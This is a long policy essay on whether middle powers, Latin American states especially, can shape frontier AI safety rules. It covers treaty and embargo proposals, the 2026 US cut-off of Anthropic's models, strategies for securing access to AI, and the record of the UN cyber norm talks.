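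In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It relies instead on the United States and China to lead a halt. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and restrict research that could help developers get around the limit. Because the two states do not trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners were using them. MIRI concedes that the political will for this does not yet exist.

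MIRI's plan to start with the United States and China has a clear advantage, because they hold most of the world's AI computing power and an agreement between them would cover most of it from the first day. Middle powers would mainly have to accept the limits and keep chips from being diverted. Conjecture's plan is for the case where the two countries don't agree in time, or at all. The plans could also be pursued in sequence, with a middle-power coalition pushing Washington and Beijing towards a treaty like MIRI's.

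Before signing Conjecture's agreement, a government would have to believe that superintelligence could arrive soon, that it would be disastrous even in an ally's hands, and that embargoes would slow it down rather than speed up efforts to do without the embargoed goods. Liu gives an example that casts doubt on the last belief. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own suppliers. It is also unclear whether middle powers hold enough of the supply chain for an embargo to have much effect.

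Several states that such an agreement would need have meanwhile joined the US-led Pax Silica. Japan and South Korea joined early, and the EU followed in late June 2026 after France initially opposed it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that states align with Washington by default when they have not built a complementary framework of their own. That is a reason to build one, but its members would probably be reluctant to start by threatening their main ally with an embargo.

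### Acting without Washington and Beijing

The basic doubt about all these plans is whether a coalition without the two leading AI powers can do much about frontier AI. Chatham House has published arguments on both sides. It encouraged middle-power cooperation in October, and in December its *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued that Britain could use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs the United States and China to take part. The G20 includes both countries, unlike the forum in Paris.

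Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (March 2026) is gloomier. It describes international coordination on AI as close to impossible under present conditions. The United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and middle powers struggle with a widening capacity gap. It recommends that states and companies prepare for an AI-driven crisis and plan how to use the aftermath.

The Paris declaration does not refute the pessimistic view, since its signatories gave up very little and the two most important governments did not sign it. But if that view is right, a coalition could still prepare for a crisis, when governments that suddenly wanted common tests or a way to exchange incident reports would have to use whatever already existed. A few states that had spent two years developing and testing such methods could offer them to everyone else. The coalition's small size would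 then matter less than whether its methods worked and outsiders trusted them.

### Who gets invited

No Latin American state appears on either list of Paris signatories. India, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa are also missing, as are some rich countries, including Germany and South Korea. The declaration gives an international network of government institutes, formerly known as the network of AI safety institutes, a role in comparing test methods. The network's founding members in 2024 included Kenya but no Latin American state.

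Thaís Dória and Gustavo de Carvalho make the general criticism in *Whose Middle Power Moment?* (2026), written for the South African think tank SAIIA. They point out that Carney's speech leaves open whether he was addressing only the usual Western middle powers or also states such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, whose relationship to the old order is very different. They add that "variable geometry" is less new than it sounds. Latin American writers on autonomy have long studied how weaker states can gain room for manoeuvre, and the Non-Aligned Movement practised something similar during the Cold War.

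Dória and de Carvalho, who were not writing about AI, warn mainly against "partnerships of misrecognition", in which governments use the same terms but expect different things. The term "safety" could easily cause this problem in AI governance. The Paris signatories use it to mean preventing dangerous misuse and loss of control, whereas many Latin American organisations use it to mean protecting privacy, preventing discrimination and ensuring human oversight of decisions about people's lives. A Brazilian minister and a Norwegian one could sign the same sentence on safe AI and have incompatible plans for carrying it out.

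The criticism that these coalitions are rich-country clubs is mostly true of Paris. Eight of the nine governments on the Dutch list are those of high-income countries, and the exception is Sierra Leone. The inclusion of Bahrain, a monarchy, suggests that the organisers were not applying Carney's test of like-minded democracy.

Carney partly addressed this in his speech, saying that some coalitions would include the vast majority of nations and that Canada's path was open to any country willing to take it. Canada was also negotiating trade agreements with India and with Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. The Paris declaration remains open to new endorsements, and the number of governments on its list grew by half within about a day. Some absent states may also have declined an invitation. Brazil's president, for example, might not want to sign a text that a smaller group had written.

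Being able to endorse a finished text is worth much less than helping to draft it. Supporters could answer that a working coalition needs members who contribute something, such as skilled testers, a large market or control over supplies, and that more signatories would only slow it down. That seems to me a reasonable way to choose members, but it does not explain the Paris list, since Brazil has a far larger market than Norway or Finland.

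The omission would weaken some plans more than others. Shared testing could go ahead without Latin America, though it would probably miss failures that show up mainly in Spanish, Portuguese or indigenous languages. The omission would weaken market conditions more, because a developer shut out of Canada and Europe could still sell in Brazil, Mexico and India. It would weaken an embargo most, since every large economy outside the embargo is a possible route around it.

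## The case for securing access or governing use instead

Some writers doubt that middle powers should put much effort into rules for frontier models, whether at the UN or in a small coalition. Some of them think a country first needs reliable access to AI and the skills and computing power to use it. Others think middle powers cannot bind frontier developers, whatever they agree among themselves, and should instead govern how people use the models.

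A government could accept either view without the other. It could sign a deal for access and leave use unregulated, or regulate use strictly while its companies run models that anyone can download. The two can also conflict, since a country that badly wants the newest models has a reason not to antagonize their suppliers.

### The June 2026 cut-off

The best example for people who put access first came in June 2026. The American company Anthropic had announced that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries could use Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to end all foreign access (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

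On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from offering Mythos 5 or its more limited public version, Fable 5, to any foreign national. It used export controls, which normally keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers. According to Fortune (2026), the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Brookings explains that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. The administration also restricted the release of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6.

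Anthropic regained permission to offer Mythos 5 on a limited basis a few days before the end of June. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the company no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5. This ended a standoff of 18 days, by the count in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

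The order made no exception for allies. It also showed that Washington could apply export controls to a model used over the internet, not only to chips. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this an escalation and advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

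Still, the cut-off was short and covered only the newest models, so a ministry or company abroad could have gone back to an older one. The episode is much better evidence that Washington can withdraw access than that losing access would be ruinous. How much a country would lose depends on the alternatives available to it.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and colleagues base their advice on that last point. They consider how fast frontier AI progresses and how large the "frontier premium" is, meaning the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. Each can be high or low, which gives four scenarios.

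In the Chokepoint World scenario, AI progress is fast and the leading developers are far ahead of the rest. One company or a small group builds advanced systems that others can't easily copy. Large amounts of computing power drive the gains, and the leading companies learn to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. The United States keeps its lead in chips, partly through export controls, and American systems move further ahead of Chinese ones. The US government then has both the motive and the ability to restrict the best models. Its allies might lobby for a tiered system that gives their government agencies access, but the public would not get the most powerful models.

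In this scenario, they advise some middle powers to secure continued access by finding a position in the AI supply chain, or another form of interdependence, that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off.

They call the other three worlds Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. In Tiered Access, the gap is large but progress is slow, so the disadvantage of being a tier below the best grows slowly and a government has time to negotiate better terms. In the other two, the gap is small, so a country that loses an American model can replace it with something nearly as good, and the main constraint becomes how well its own hospitals, firms and ministries use AI. Fast progress would force them to change quickly or fall behind in Transform or Die, while slower progress would let them adopt AI where its benefits were clear in Adopt for Advantage.

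Governments have to choose a strategy before they know how AI will develop. Winter-Levy and colleagues think that leverage at supply-chain chokepoints is useful in almost all scenarios, and most useful in those where AI threatens middle powers most. Where the right choice is unclear, they recommend keeping options open, gathering information and hedging against the worst outcomes. They also warn against waiting for certainty, citing Taiwan, which they say would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

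The gap probably differs by use, which complicates Carnegie's scheme because a country could be in two of its worlds at once. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that models close to the frontier are enough for most purposes in manufacturing, health care and shipping, with some military uses as exceptions. A Brazilian hospital might therefore lose little by summarising patient records with last year's model, but its security team might be at a serious disadvantage using that model against attackers who had this year's.

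### What it costs to build instead of buy

Few countries worried about losing access to frontier models can afford to build their own. Brookings cites a Stanford estimate that private investors put almost $286 billion into American AI in 2025, more than 23 times the figure for China. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* puts the two countries' combined share of global AI investment that year at over 70%.

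| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, United States | almost $286 billion | 2025 |
| Private AI investment, China (omits much state-directed money) | $12.4 billion | 2025 |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, much of it for AI | over $700 billion, expected | 2026 |
| EU "gigafactories" (large AI computing centres), public and private money | about €30 billion ($35 billion) | tender opened July 2026 |
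| Brazil's national AI plan | about R$23 billion ($4 billion) | 2024–2028 |
| Latam-GPT, first version | about $0.55 million | launched February 2026 |

These amounts cover different things over different periods, but more careful accounting would not close gaps of this size. At most €10 billion of the European total is public money, and the rest is private investment that the EU hopes to attract.

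Brazil presented its national AI plan in July 2024. More than half the money is for innovation in business, and about a quarter is for infrastructure and research, including a supercomputer meant to rank among the world's five most powerful. Only about R$100 million, less than half a percent, is for work on regulation and governance. Regulatory work costs less than computing infrastructure, so the small share doesn't prove that Brazil cares little about rules. The government has repeatedly asked the UN for AI rules, but it is clearly also trying to build capacity at home.

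Latam-GPT is a much smaller project. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, leads it with partners across the region, and press reports at its launch put the cost of the first version at about $550,000. The project adapts one of Meta's open Llama models using Latin American data to handle the region's languages, history and institutions better. It could not replace Mythos, but its operators hold a copy of the model, so no one in Washington could switch it off as the Commerce Department did with Mythos. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes countries such as Brazil and Mexico as experimenting with their own AI strategies without trying to win on model capabilities, a description that fits both projects.

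Richer middle powers get further in developing their own AI, but they still depend on foreign technology. South Korea produced eight notable AI models in 2025, against 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to South Korean government figures that Brookings cites. Japan's Noetra project, which has investment from 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robots and factories. Its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export controls.

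The most ambitious proposal is for allied democracies to share the cost of building their own frontier models. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Anton Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie, estimated that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, though he thought it probably wouldn't happen. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the five American companies expect to spend in 2026. The members would have to agree on who hosts the data centres and who gets the contracts, and EU states already fight over both.

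### Cheaper ways to secure access

Most writers who put capacity first recommend something more modest, often called sovereign AI, in which a state tries to own or control some of the AI it depends on. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four approaches. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the two superpowers, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries.

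The simplest strategy is alignment, which Argentina has pursued with Washington. An aligned state commits fully to one superpower's technology and in return expects guaranteed access, preferential treatment, security and lower costs. Chatham House considers alignment the most coherent path for many middle powers. A country that specializes has more to bargain with, since it could offer a frontier AI company a scarce capability in exchange for long-term access to its models.

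Brookings calls its proposal "modular sovereignty". Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would pool what needs scale, such as large training runs and computing power, while each country kept control over how it applied the results. The group would concentrate on systems where it matters who operates them and under whose laws, such as electricity grids, hospitals, ports and railways. Governments would commit to buying from one another, which would give new suppliers customers. Members would still use American and Chinese models where these were cheap and secure, and keep open models as a fallback.

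Even this would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings thinks existing European and national instruments could plausibly provide only tens of billions. Brookings still prefers this approach to relying on law, and calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". The EU's rules have changed how American technology companies behave, but they have not given Europe anything to use if those companies leave.

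### When the supplier changes its mind

The best reply to the access view is that whoever grants access can also withdraw it. The fifteen partner countries had done what an access strategy recommends, but they lost access to the model within two weeks. A contract with Anthropic would not have protected them, because the company was obeying its own government. In June a government department overruled one of the leading AI firms in an evening, which counts against the argument in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (Newman, 2026) that private firms are writing the rules of the AI era.

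Access can also come with conditions. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI in June. According to Brookings, the draft treats joining the US-led Pax Silica as incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target appears to be China's new AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, so the draft is evidence of what some officials want, not of settled policy.

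A state that relies on the United States for its models will be slow to regulate American developers. This is the access view's main drawback for frontier safety, and it would affect the whole coalition if the members with the most to offer a patron were the first to make separate deals.

Supporters of access can answer that dependence is a reason to acquire leverage first. The research group Forethought proposes that middle powers start by keeping as much economic and military leverage as they can, above all by insisting on access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. They would then use that leverage to ensure that any superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. This second step amounts to a frontier safety norm, since it is a rule about how a model must behave, built in before release. Middle powers would still depend on a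 patron, however, because they would need to verify what was inside a model that someone else had trained.

### Leicht's argument against binding developers from outside

The second view does not depend on access being scarce. Its fullest statement comes from Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, an essay addressed to people who work on catastrophic risks from AI. Many of them hope to use middle powers as a lever on American and Chinese developers. He thinks this hope was always doubtful and is now untenable, for reasons that can be put as follows:

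1. Middle powers host no frontier developer, so they can reach one only from outside, mainly by setting conditions for selling in their markets.
2. Any condition strict enough to matter forces a company to change how it develops its models. The US government will treat this as foreign control of an American industry and resist.
3. Regulators used to avoid such resistance by working quietly on technical details. AI now attracts too much political attention for that.
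4. Safety advocates have limited people, money and credibility, and what they spend on failed attempts to bind developers is lost to work that would protect their own countries.

He concludes that they should help middle powers deploy AI well and withstand its harms.

The first premise is close to true by definition. The second has more evidence behind it now than when Leicht wrote, since President Trump rejected global AI rules at the UN in September, roughly as Leicht predicted. Leicht also expects developers that find a European requirement too burdensome to ask the administration for help and use their own economic weight. Anthropic and OpenAI did sign the Paris declaration, but it is so mild that their signatures are hardly evidence against him.

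The United States could retaliate in areas other than AI, so a government that relies on it for defence or trade has to consider those ties before it enforces a rule against an American company. Gideon Rachman's column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), in The Straits Times, argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

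Leicht is less persuasive on political attention. His example of quiet success is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which companies had built into their routines before serious opposition formed. He argues that each later attempt at regulation meets resistance sooner. He may be right about Washington, but attention can also help regulators, because voters who worry about AI may reward a government for standing up to AI developers. In September, national leaders called for binding safety measures. Calling for such measures is much easier than enforcing them, but the leaders' call suggests that attention does not only make governments more cautious.

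The fourth premise is that an attempt likely to fail would also do harm. Leicht says that advocates who ask a country to use its scarce leverage on a global mission come to look indifferent to its national interest, and then lose influence over its AI policy in general. He concedes that the safety chapter of the EU AI Act's code of practice is effective, but doubts that it adds enough to California's 2025 law to justify the effort. He credits Conjecture with being honest about what it would take to stop superintelligence from outside, but thinks its plan for sanctions and embargoes could not win support because every member would have strong reasons to defect.

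### What governing use would involve

Leicht wants middle powers to prepare for misuse, because criminals may target their richer populations while their governments are still paying little attention. He thinks their inability to regulate models could help them prepare. American officials who become worried about misuse might try to restrict the models, whereas European officials, who can't, would have to fund defences. These could include protective technologies that are ready before dangerous capabilities spread.

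He worries that AI will move income from workers in middle powers to companies in the United States. The US government can tax those companies and compensate people who lose their jobs, but most other governments have much less to tax. He also fears that AI will spread unevenly enough to set off dormant conflicts, or that desperate governments will try to halt its development by using their hold on the chip supply chain, a move he calls economically suicidal. In *The Awareness Gap*, he adds that some governments might sanction AI companies or sabotage data centres.

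Leicht also supports securing access. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete at adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. To do this, they need dependable access to it. In February 2025, well before the cut-off, Leicht had warned that states might guard the capabilities that other countries needed for their defence. His two recommendations support each other, but his argument about binding developers would hold even if every country could buy every model.

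### Risks that arise before anyone uses the model

The strongest objection is that critical risks emerge while companies are developing AI systems. Leicht himself states this as the assumption behind the work he criticises. Rules on use, like conditions for selling models, don't cover a model that a company keeps for its own research, even if someone steals it or the company loses control of it.

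Preparing for misuse would help with part of this, because banks and hospitals with better security would be harder to attack with a stolen model. It would help much less if a company lost control of a system far more capable than the people defending against it. In that case, good rules on AI use in Brazil would make little difference to Brazilians.

The size of a risk does not give Brazil any power over it, as Leicht could reply, but even a small chance of influencing a very large risk can justify some effort. How much effort depends on what Brazil would risk or give up by trying. His warnings about retaliation and lost credibility apply fully to an embargo, and fairly strongly to conditions on market access that developers would hate. They apply much less to common testing methods or a shared form for incident reports, which would place little burden on a government and which some American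 developers have asked for.

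## Have states without great cyber power shaped UN cyber norms?

UN members have negotiated over how states should behave in cyberspace for more than twenty years, far longer than they have over AI. Those negotiations are therefore the best available test of whether weaker states can use the UN to shape rules for stronger ones. People who believe weaker states can do this point to the agreed norms, the permanent forum, and the diplomats from Brazil, Singapore and El Salvador who have chaired UN cyber talks. Sceptics reply that the norms are voluntary and that the great powers accepted only what suited them.

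No official list of great cyber powers exists, but any plausible one would include the United States, China and Russia. Russia hosts no frontier AI developer and might count as a middle power in AI. But it has been one of the most influential states in the cyber talks, so its successes there are weak evidence of what Brazil or El Salvador can achieve.

### The expert groups and their Brazilian chairs

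Four of the six Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) agreed on a substantive report, as Dominioni and Persi Paoli note in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (2026), which they edited for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The first and fifth groups did not agree on one.

The fourth group's 2015 report contains the eleven voluntary norms that states still use. Under these norms, a state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, or attack the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents. It should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for wrongful cyber acts, and it should encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly. In 2021 states confirmed that the norms do not replace or alter their binding duties under international law, according to Digital Watch's *OEWG 2019-2021 final substantive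 report*.

A Brazilian diplomat, Carlos Perez, chaired the 2015 group, and another, Guilherme Patriota, chaired the sixth, which reported in 2021. It is hard to tell how much Brazil shaped the norms, because the groups met behind closed doors and their reports don't attribute any sentence to a state or a chair. Some of the best-known norms also match what the United States wanted. In May 2015, a month before the group finished, the US secretary of state, John Kerry, publicly called on states to leave critical infrastructure and emergency teams alone.

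The safest claim is that Brazilian chairs twice brought the United States, China, Russia and more than a dozen other states to an agreement, in 2015 and 2021. The 2021 report kept the eleven norms from 2015 and added guidance on what states should do to follow each one. The group that met between them, under a German chair, did not reach agreement, probably more because of the politics of 2017 than because of the chair.

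That group broke down over how international law applies to cyber operations. Its draft covered self-defence, countermeasures and humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight. Cuba's expert, Miguel Rodríguez, objected publicly that including these would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations and give states an excuse to punish or attack others. The group worked by consensus, so one objection was enough to stop the report. But Russia and China reportedly had similar objections, so the draft would probably have failed even if Cuba had accepted it.

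Cuba's argument still seems to have influenced the sixth group, which did not include Cuba. In 2021 the group noted that humanitarian law applies in armed conflict, and added that recalling the law's principles does not legitimise or encourage conflict, which answers Cuba's complaint almost directly. Cuba was not satisfied, and in July 2025, after governments adopted a later report, it still warned against "tacitly consenting to the possibility of armed conflict in cyberspace", according to the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025). A state with modest cyber forces can apparently help delay a text for years and obtain a qualifying clause, at least when great powers share its objection.

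### Two rival forums become one

After the 2017 failure, governments disagreed about who should continue the work. Russia proposed an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) that any UN member could join, while the United States proposed a sixth expert group. The General Assembly created both. Two years later it approved a second OEWG, and in 2022 it again backed two competing plans. One was a French-led Programme of Action, a permanent forum to help states carry out the existing norms. The other would keep discussion of future forums inside the OEWG. *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (Mráz and Filipová, 2026) gives the votes.

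| Year | Proposal | Led by | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | First OEWG | Russia | 119 | 46 | 14 |
| 2018 | Sixth GGE | United States | 138 | 12 | 16 |
| 2020 (committee vote) | Second OEWG | Russia | 104 | 50 | 20 |
| 2022 | Programme of Action | France | 156 | 7 | 14 |
| 2022 | Settling the question within the OEWG | Russia | 112 | 52 | 8 |

The UN has 193 members, so at least 64 states must have voted for both proposals in 2018 and at least 75 for both in 2022. These states would not choose between the camps. Small delegations also could not easily staff two sets of meetings on the same subject.

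At the second OEWG's first session, in December 2021, Costa Rica and others suggested a single forum. By 2023 Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa were also calling for one, and that July all members agreed that the next forum would be permanent and "single-track". Mráz and Filipová attribute the result partly to sustained pressure from many delegations that feared another split. This is probably the best evidence that states without great cyber power shaped an outcome, though they influenced the forum rather than the rules.

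The second OEWG also brought more states into the discussion. Between 71 and 92 states spoke at each session, according to *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026). In GRULAC, the UN's Latin American and Caribbean group, 12 to 17 of the 33 members spoke, or 36% to 52%, close to the 37% to 48% for the UN as a whole. The African group's numbers rose sharply, doubling in some sessions, while GRULAC's fell slightly towards the end. These counts leave out states that only aligned themselves with a group's statement, so they understate participation somewhat.

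A few Latin American delegations did much of the region's talking. On the agenda item about threats, 46 delegations spoke at least ten times, including nine from the UN's Latin American and Caribbean Group (GRULAC): Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. No English-speaking Caribbean state spoke that often. Rich countries paid for some of the wider participation. Seven governments, including those of the United States, Britain and Australia, sponsored a fellowship for women working on cyber diplomacy, and by Australia's count the fellows delivered about a quarter of all statements.

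### Who got what they proposed

Tracing a state's proposals into the final text is a better measure of its influence than counting how often it spoke. The OEWG, unlike the GGEs, published enough of its papers to make this possible.

The OEWG's most practical product is a directory of officials whom governments can contact during a cyber incident, so that one state does not mistake another's accident for an attack. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) traces the idea to the GGE's 2013 report, which mentioned national contacts, and its 2015 report, which proposed a directory. The OEWG agreed to create one in 2022. It opened on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states and had contacts from 116 by February 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025).

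Russia says the directory was its initiative. Germany, Jordan, the Netherlands, Serbia, Switzerland and Thailand also backed it early, while the United States and China had doubts about matters such as cost, sovereignty and overlap with existing networks. Many delegations drew on directories that regional bodies in Europe, South-East Asia and the Americas already ran.

A great power may well deserve the credit for the directory, but smaller states helped make it usable, mainly by contributing to its design. Costa Rica, El Salvador, Estonia, Malaysia and Singapore raised practical issues such as the types of contact needed, simulation exercises and "ping" tests, in which officials must confirm receipt of an email within 24 hours. These ideas won little support at first but passed later, when delegates presented them as ways to make the directory work. The first ping test took place in June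 2024.

Kenya had less success with its proposal for a voluntary UN repository of cyber threats. States would have used it to share technical signs of an attack and ways to limit the damage, without naming a culprit. Many delegations showed interest, including Argentina, Chile, Ecuador, Germany, Ghana and India. *Existing and potential threats* (Persi Paoli, Rafiq and Igwe, 2026) says that states left the repository out of the 2023 progress report because of worries about politicisation, after a debate that included China, Cuba and Nicaragua. The United States liked the idea of sharing information but warned against duplicating the channels that technical teams already used. Later reports also left the repository out. Kenya did get some language in 2023 on poorer states' lack of capacity.

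In May 2025, Canada and Chile coordinated a paper from a cross-regional group on giving companies, researchers and civil society access to the UN talks. A single state could keep an organisation out, often without explanation. The sponsors wanted practical arrangements for outside groups to participate meaningfully, and some states argued for more flexible rules in the smaller, more technical meetings. Portugal suggested falling back on a majority vote when only a few states objected to an organisation.

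In the final report, states kept the right to object to applicants, but they added some transparency provisions and asked the chair to consult on disputed cases. Delegates from countries as different as Brazil, France, Iran and the United States had already accepted that outsiders would have "a voice, not a vote", so the dispute was only about their right to be heard. Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes* reports that several civil society groups found the result too weak.

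When the OEWG adopted its final report in July 2025, Latin American states were fairly frank about what they had won and lost in their statements in the United Nations compendium. The table combines these statements with UNIDIR's record of the talks.

| What they wanted | Latin American backers | Outcome in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| A thematic group on building cyber skills and institutions | Argentina, Brazil, El Salvador, Uruguay | Included |
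| A reference to encryption that can withstand quantum computers | El Salvador | Included |
| A thematic group on international law | Brazil, El Salvador | Left out |
| A list of critical sectors, such as health, energy and water | El Salvador | Deleted |
| A "people-centered" approach to ransomware | El Salvador | Deleted |
| Easier access for outside organisations | Brazil, Chile | Mostly refused |
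| New, legally binding obligations | Cuba, Nicaragua | Left for future talks |

Most of what they won required little of the great powers, while a group on international law might have led to closer scrutiny of military cyber operations. The skills group was still a modest gain. Argentina said that it and many countries in its region had backed the group throughout, and the United States said it was pleased to have "found a path to retaining" it, which suggests that someone had wanted to drop it. Egypt and the Arab Group complained that the group would lack adequate funding.

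Under the consensus rule, every successful proposal needed the great powers' agreement, whoever thought of it. Their agreement does not show that they would have raised the matter themselves.

### How AI got into the text

El Salvador, Germany and Kenya raised large language models at the opening meeting of the OEWG's fourth session in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. Mauritius and Singapore did so later that week. El Salvador's concerns included AI-written malware, weaknesses in AI systems and decisions that software might make without human involvement. It also pointed out that AI could help defenders.

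China objected during the same session. Russia objected in July, as did Nicaragua on behalf of a group of like-minded states. They argued that AI lay outside the OEWG's mandate and belonged in other UN processes. Despite these objections, the threat section of the 2025 final report covered both AI and quantum computing.

But the wording became milder over time. States had mostly described AI as a "threat multiplier", something that makes existing dangers worse. In the final report, they call technologies neutral and say these can expand development opportunities as well as complicate threats. Some objectors were still dissatisfied. Cuba recorded that there was no common understanding on the "supposed neutrality" of these technologies, and Russia complained about attempts to split the agenda into separate topics such as AI.

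El Salvador and its allies had put a subject on the agenda over the objections of two great cyber powers. It's less clear how much difference El Salvador made, since Germany spoke at the same meeting and ChatGPT was hard to ignore in early 2023. The result also only described a problem. There are still eleven norms, and none covers what states should do about AI models.

### The Global Mechanism under López

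Members elected El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, by acclamation to chair the OEWG's successor, the Global Mechanism. El Salvador had wanted several things that the OEWG refused, including the group on international law, so her term is a useful test of how many of them a chair can still secure.

At the first substantive session, on 20–24 July 2026, members agreed on provisional agendas for that year's plenary and the next one. They had more difficulty agreeing on the two new thematic groups, one on security challenges and one on capacity building. EU Cyber Direct reports that delegations disagreed about how a forum that belongs to states should take organisational decisions between plenaries, but did not object to the people chosen to run the groups.

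The session was also the first real test of the rules on outside organisations. Those with formal status at the UN's Economic and Social Council can attend the plenaries, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*, while others have to apply. In the first round, 92 applied and states blocked 50, including groups that had contributed to the talks for years. The modest reform of 2025 lets the chair consult objecting states but not overrule them. López consulted them, and none changed its position.

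The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. Some delegations think the groups can hear from a wider range of experts than the plenary admits because they are informal, while others want the plenary's restrictions to apply to the groups too. This matters for AI because companies and research groups hold much of the knowledge about how models find and exploit software flaws. Anything the groups recommend must then pass the plenary by consensus, according to Global Partners Digital (2026).

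Egypt said in 2025 that the Arab Group would ask the Mechanism's chair to hold a round table on international law. López may therefore soon face a choice that is more clearly hers. If she holds the round table, she will reopen a subject to which the final report gave no dedicated group, though states would still be free to ignore what anyone said there.

### What a chair or a sponsor can move

The record suggests that a skilful chair's influence is greatest over the order of discussion and the choice of words. Burhan Gafoor, the Singaporean ambassador who ran the second OEWG, sent delegations guiding questions before each session, which steered them towards particular problems. He settled general principles first and left the hardest disputes until late. When the names of the rival plans had come to signal loyalty to one side, he helped members move to neutral ones, and they eventually settled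 on "Global Mechanism". States could then combine periodic reviews and a focus on implementation from the French-led plan with open plenaries from the Russian-backed one, without anyone having to concede defeat.

A chair can propose a compromise but cannot override a state that rejects it, and even Gafoor could not get everything he proposed into the text. He drafted a voluntary checklist of steps for carrying out the eleven norms, and the EU and Malta both regretted that the final report did not adequately reflect it. UNODA, the UN disarmament office that serves as the Mechanism's secretariat, says negotiation and decisions belong exclusively to member states.

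Proposals seem more likely to succeed if they are voluntary, need few resources and build on something states have already accepted. Ping tests met these conditions once the directory existed. Kenya's proposed repository would have needed a new institution, and some states feared it would become political even though it was not meant to name attackers. Both proposals were for sharing information, so their subject alone cannot explain why their results differed.

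No state has used the UN talks to create binding duties. Russia, Cuba and Nicaragua want a new treaty on cyber security, while some states, such as Israel, see no need for one and others want to carry out the existing norms first. Mráz and Filipová add that proposals for a UN role in attributing attacks, or for detailed reviews of what states do at home, failed to win consensus. China had suggested a form of cooperation on attribution, so great powers' proposals can fail in these talks too.

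Compliance with the norms is harder to judge. In May 2022 the United States, Britain and the EU blamed Russia for a cyberattack on the Viasat satellite network, which cut internet access in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe as the Russian invasion began. Russia, which denies conducting such attacks, had joined the 2015 consensus against damaging critical infrastructure. The UN talks could not settle whether Russia had broken the norm, because states kept language on attribution out of their reports. The norms may have prevented other attacks, but there is no public record of operations that governments quietly cancelled.

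Researchers could settle some of the dispute about influence with existing documents. States submitted 198 working papers to the second OEWG, and a researcher could check how often ideas from states without great cyber power reached the agreed reports, compared with ideas from the United States, China and Russia. Ideas that a great power first opposed would be the best evidence of influence. For the expert groups, researchers would need the successive drafts or participants' notes. Evidence on compliance would have to come from inside governments, such as military rules that cite the norms or records of an operation that officials dropped because of them. It would also help to know how often governments have used the directory in a real incident.

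### From government hackers to AI companies

Even a complete answer to this question would apply only partly to frontier AI. The eleven UN cyber norms are about what states do, and a government can order its own hackers to stop. Frontier AI safety norms are mainly about what private companies do, so a government that accepts one still has to make its companies follow it.

Under one UN cyber norm, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. A similar norm for AI might be that a state should not knowingly let a developer on its territory run a model that endangers other countries. This would place a duty on the United States and China as hosts, but either could refuse it under the consensus rule. A voluntary version would leave each of them to decide what it had "knowingly" allowed.

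One advantage of AI is that an evaluator with access can test a model before anything goes wrong, whereas outsiders usually learn of a secret cyber operation after it has done its damage, if at all. But this depends on developers and independent experts taking part, and the cyber talks have been bad at including them. Dominioni notes that proposals for companies to have their own emergency contacts met with caution, including from the United States and China.

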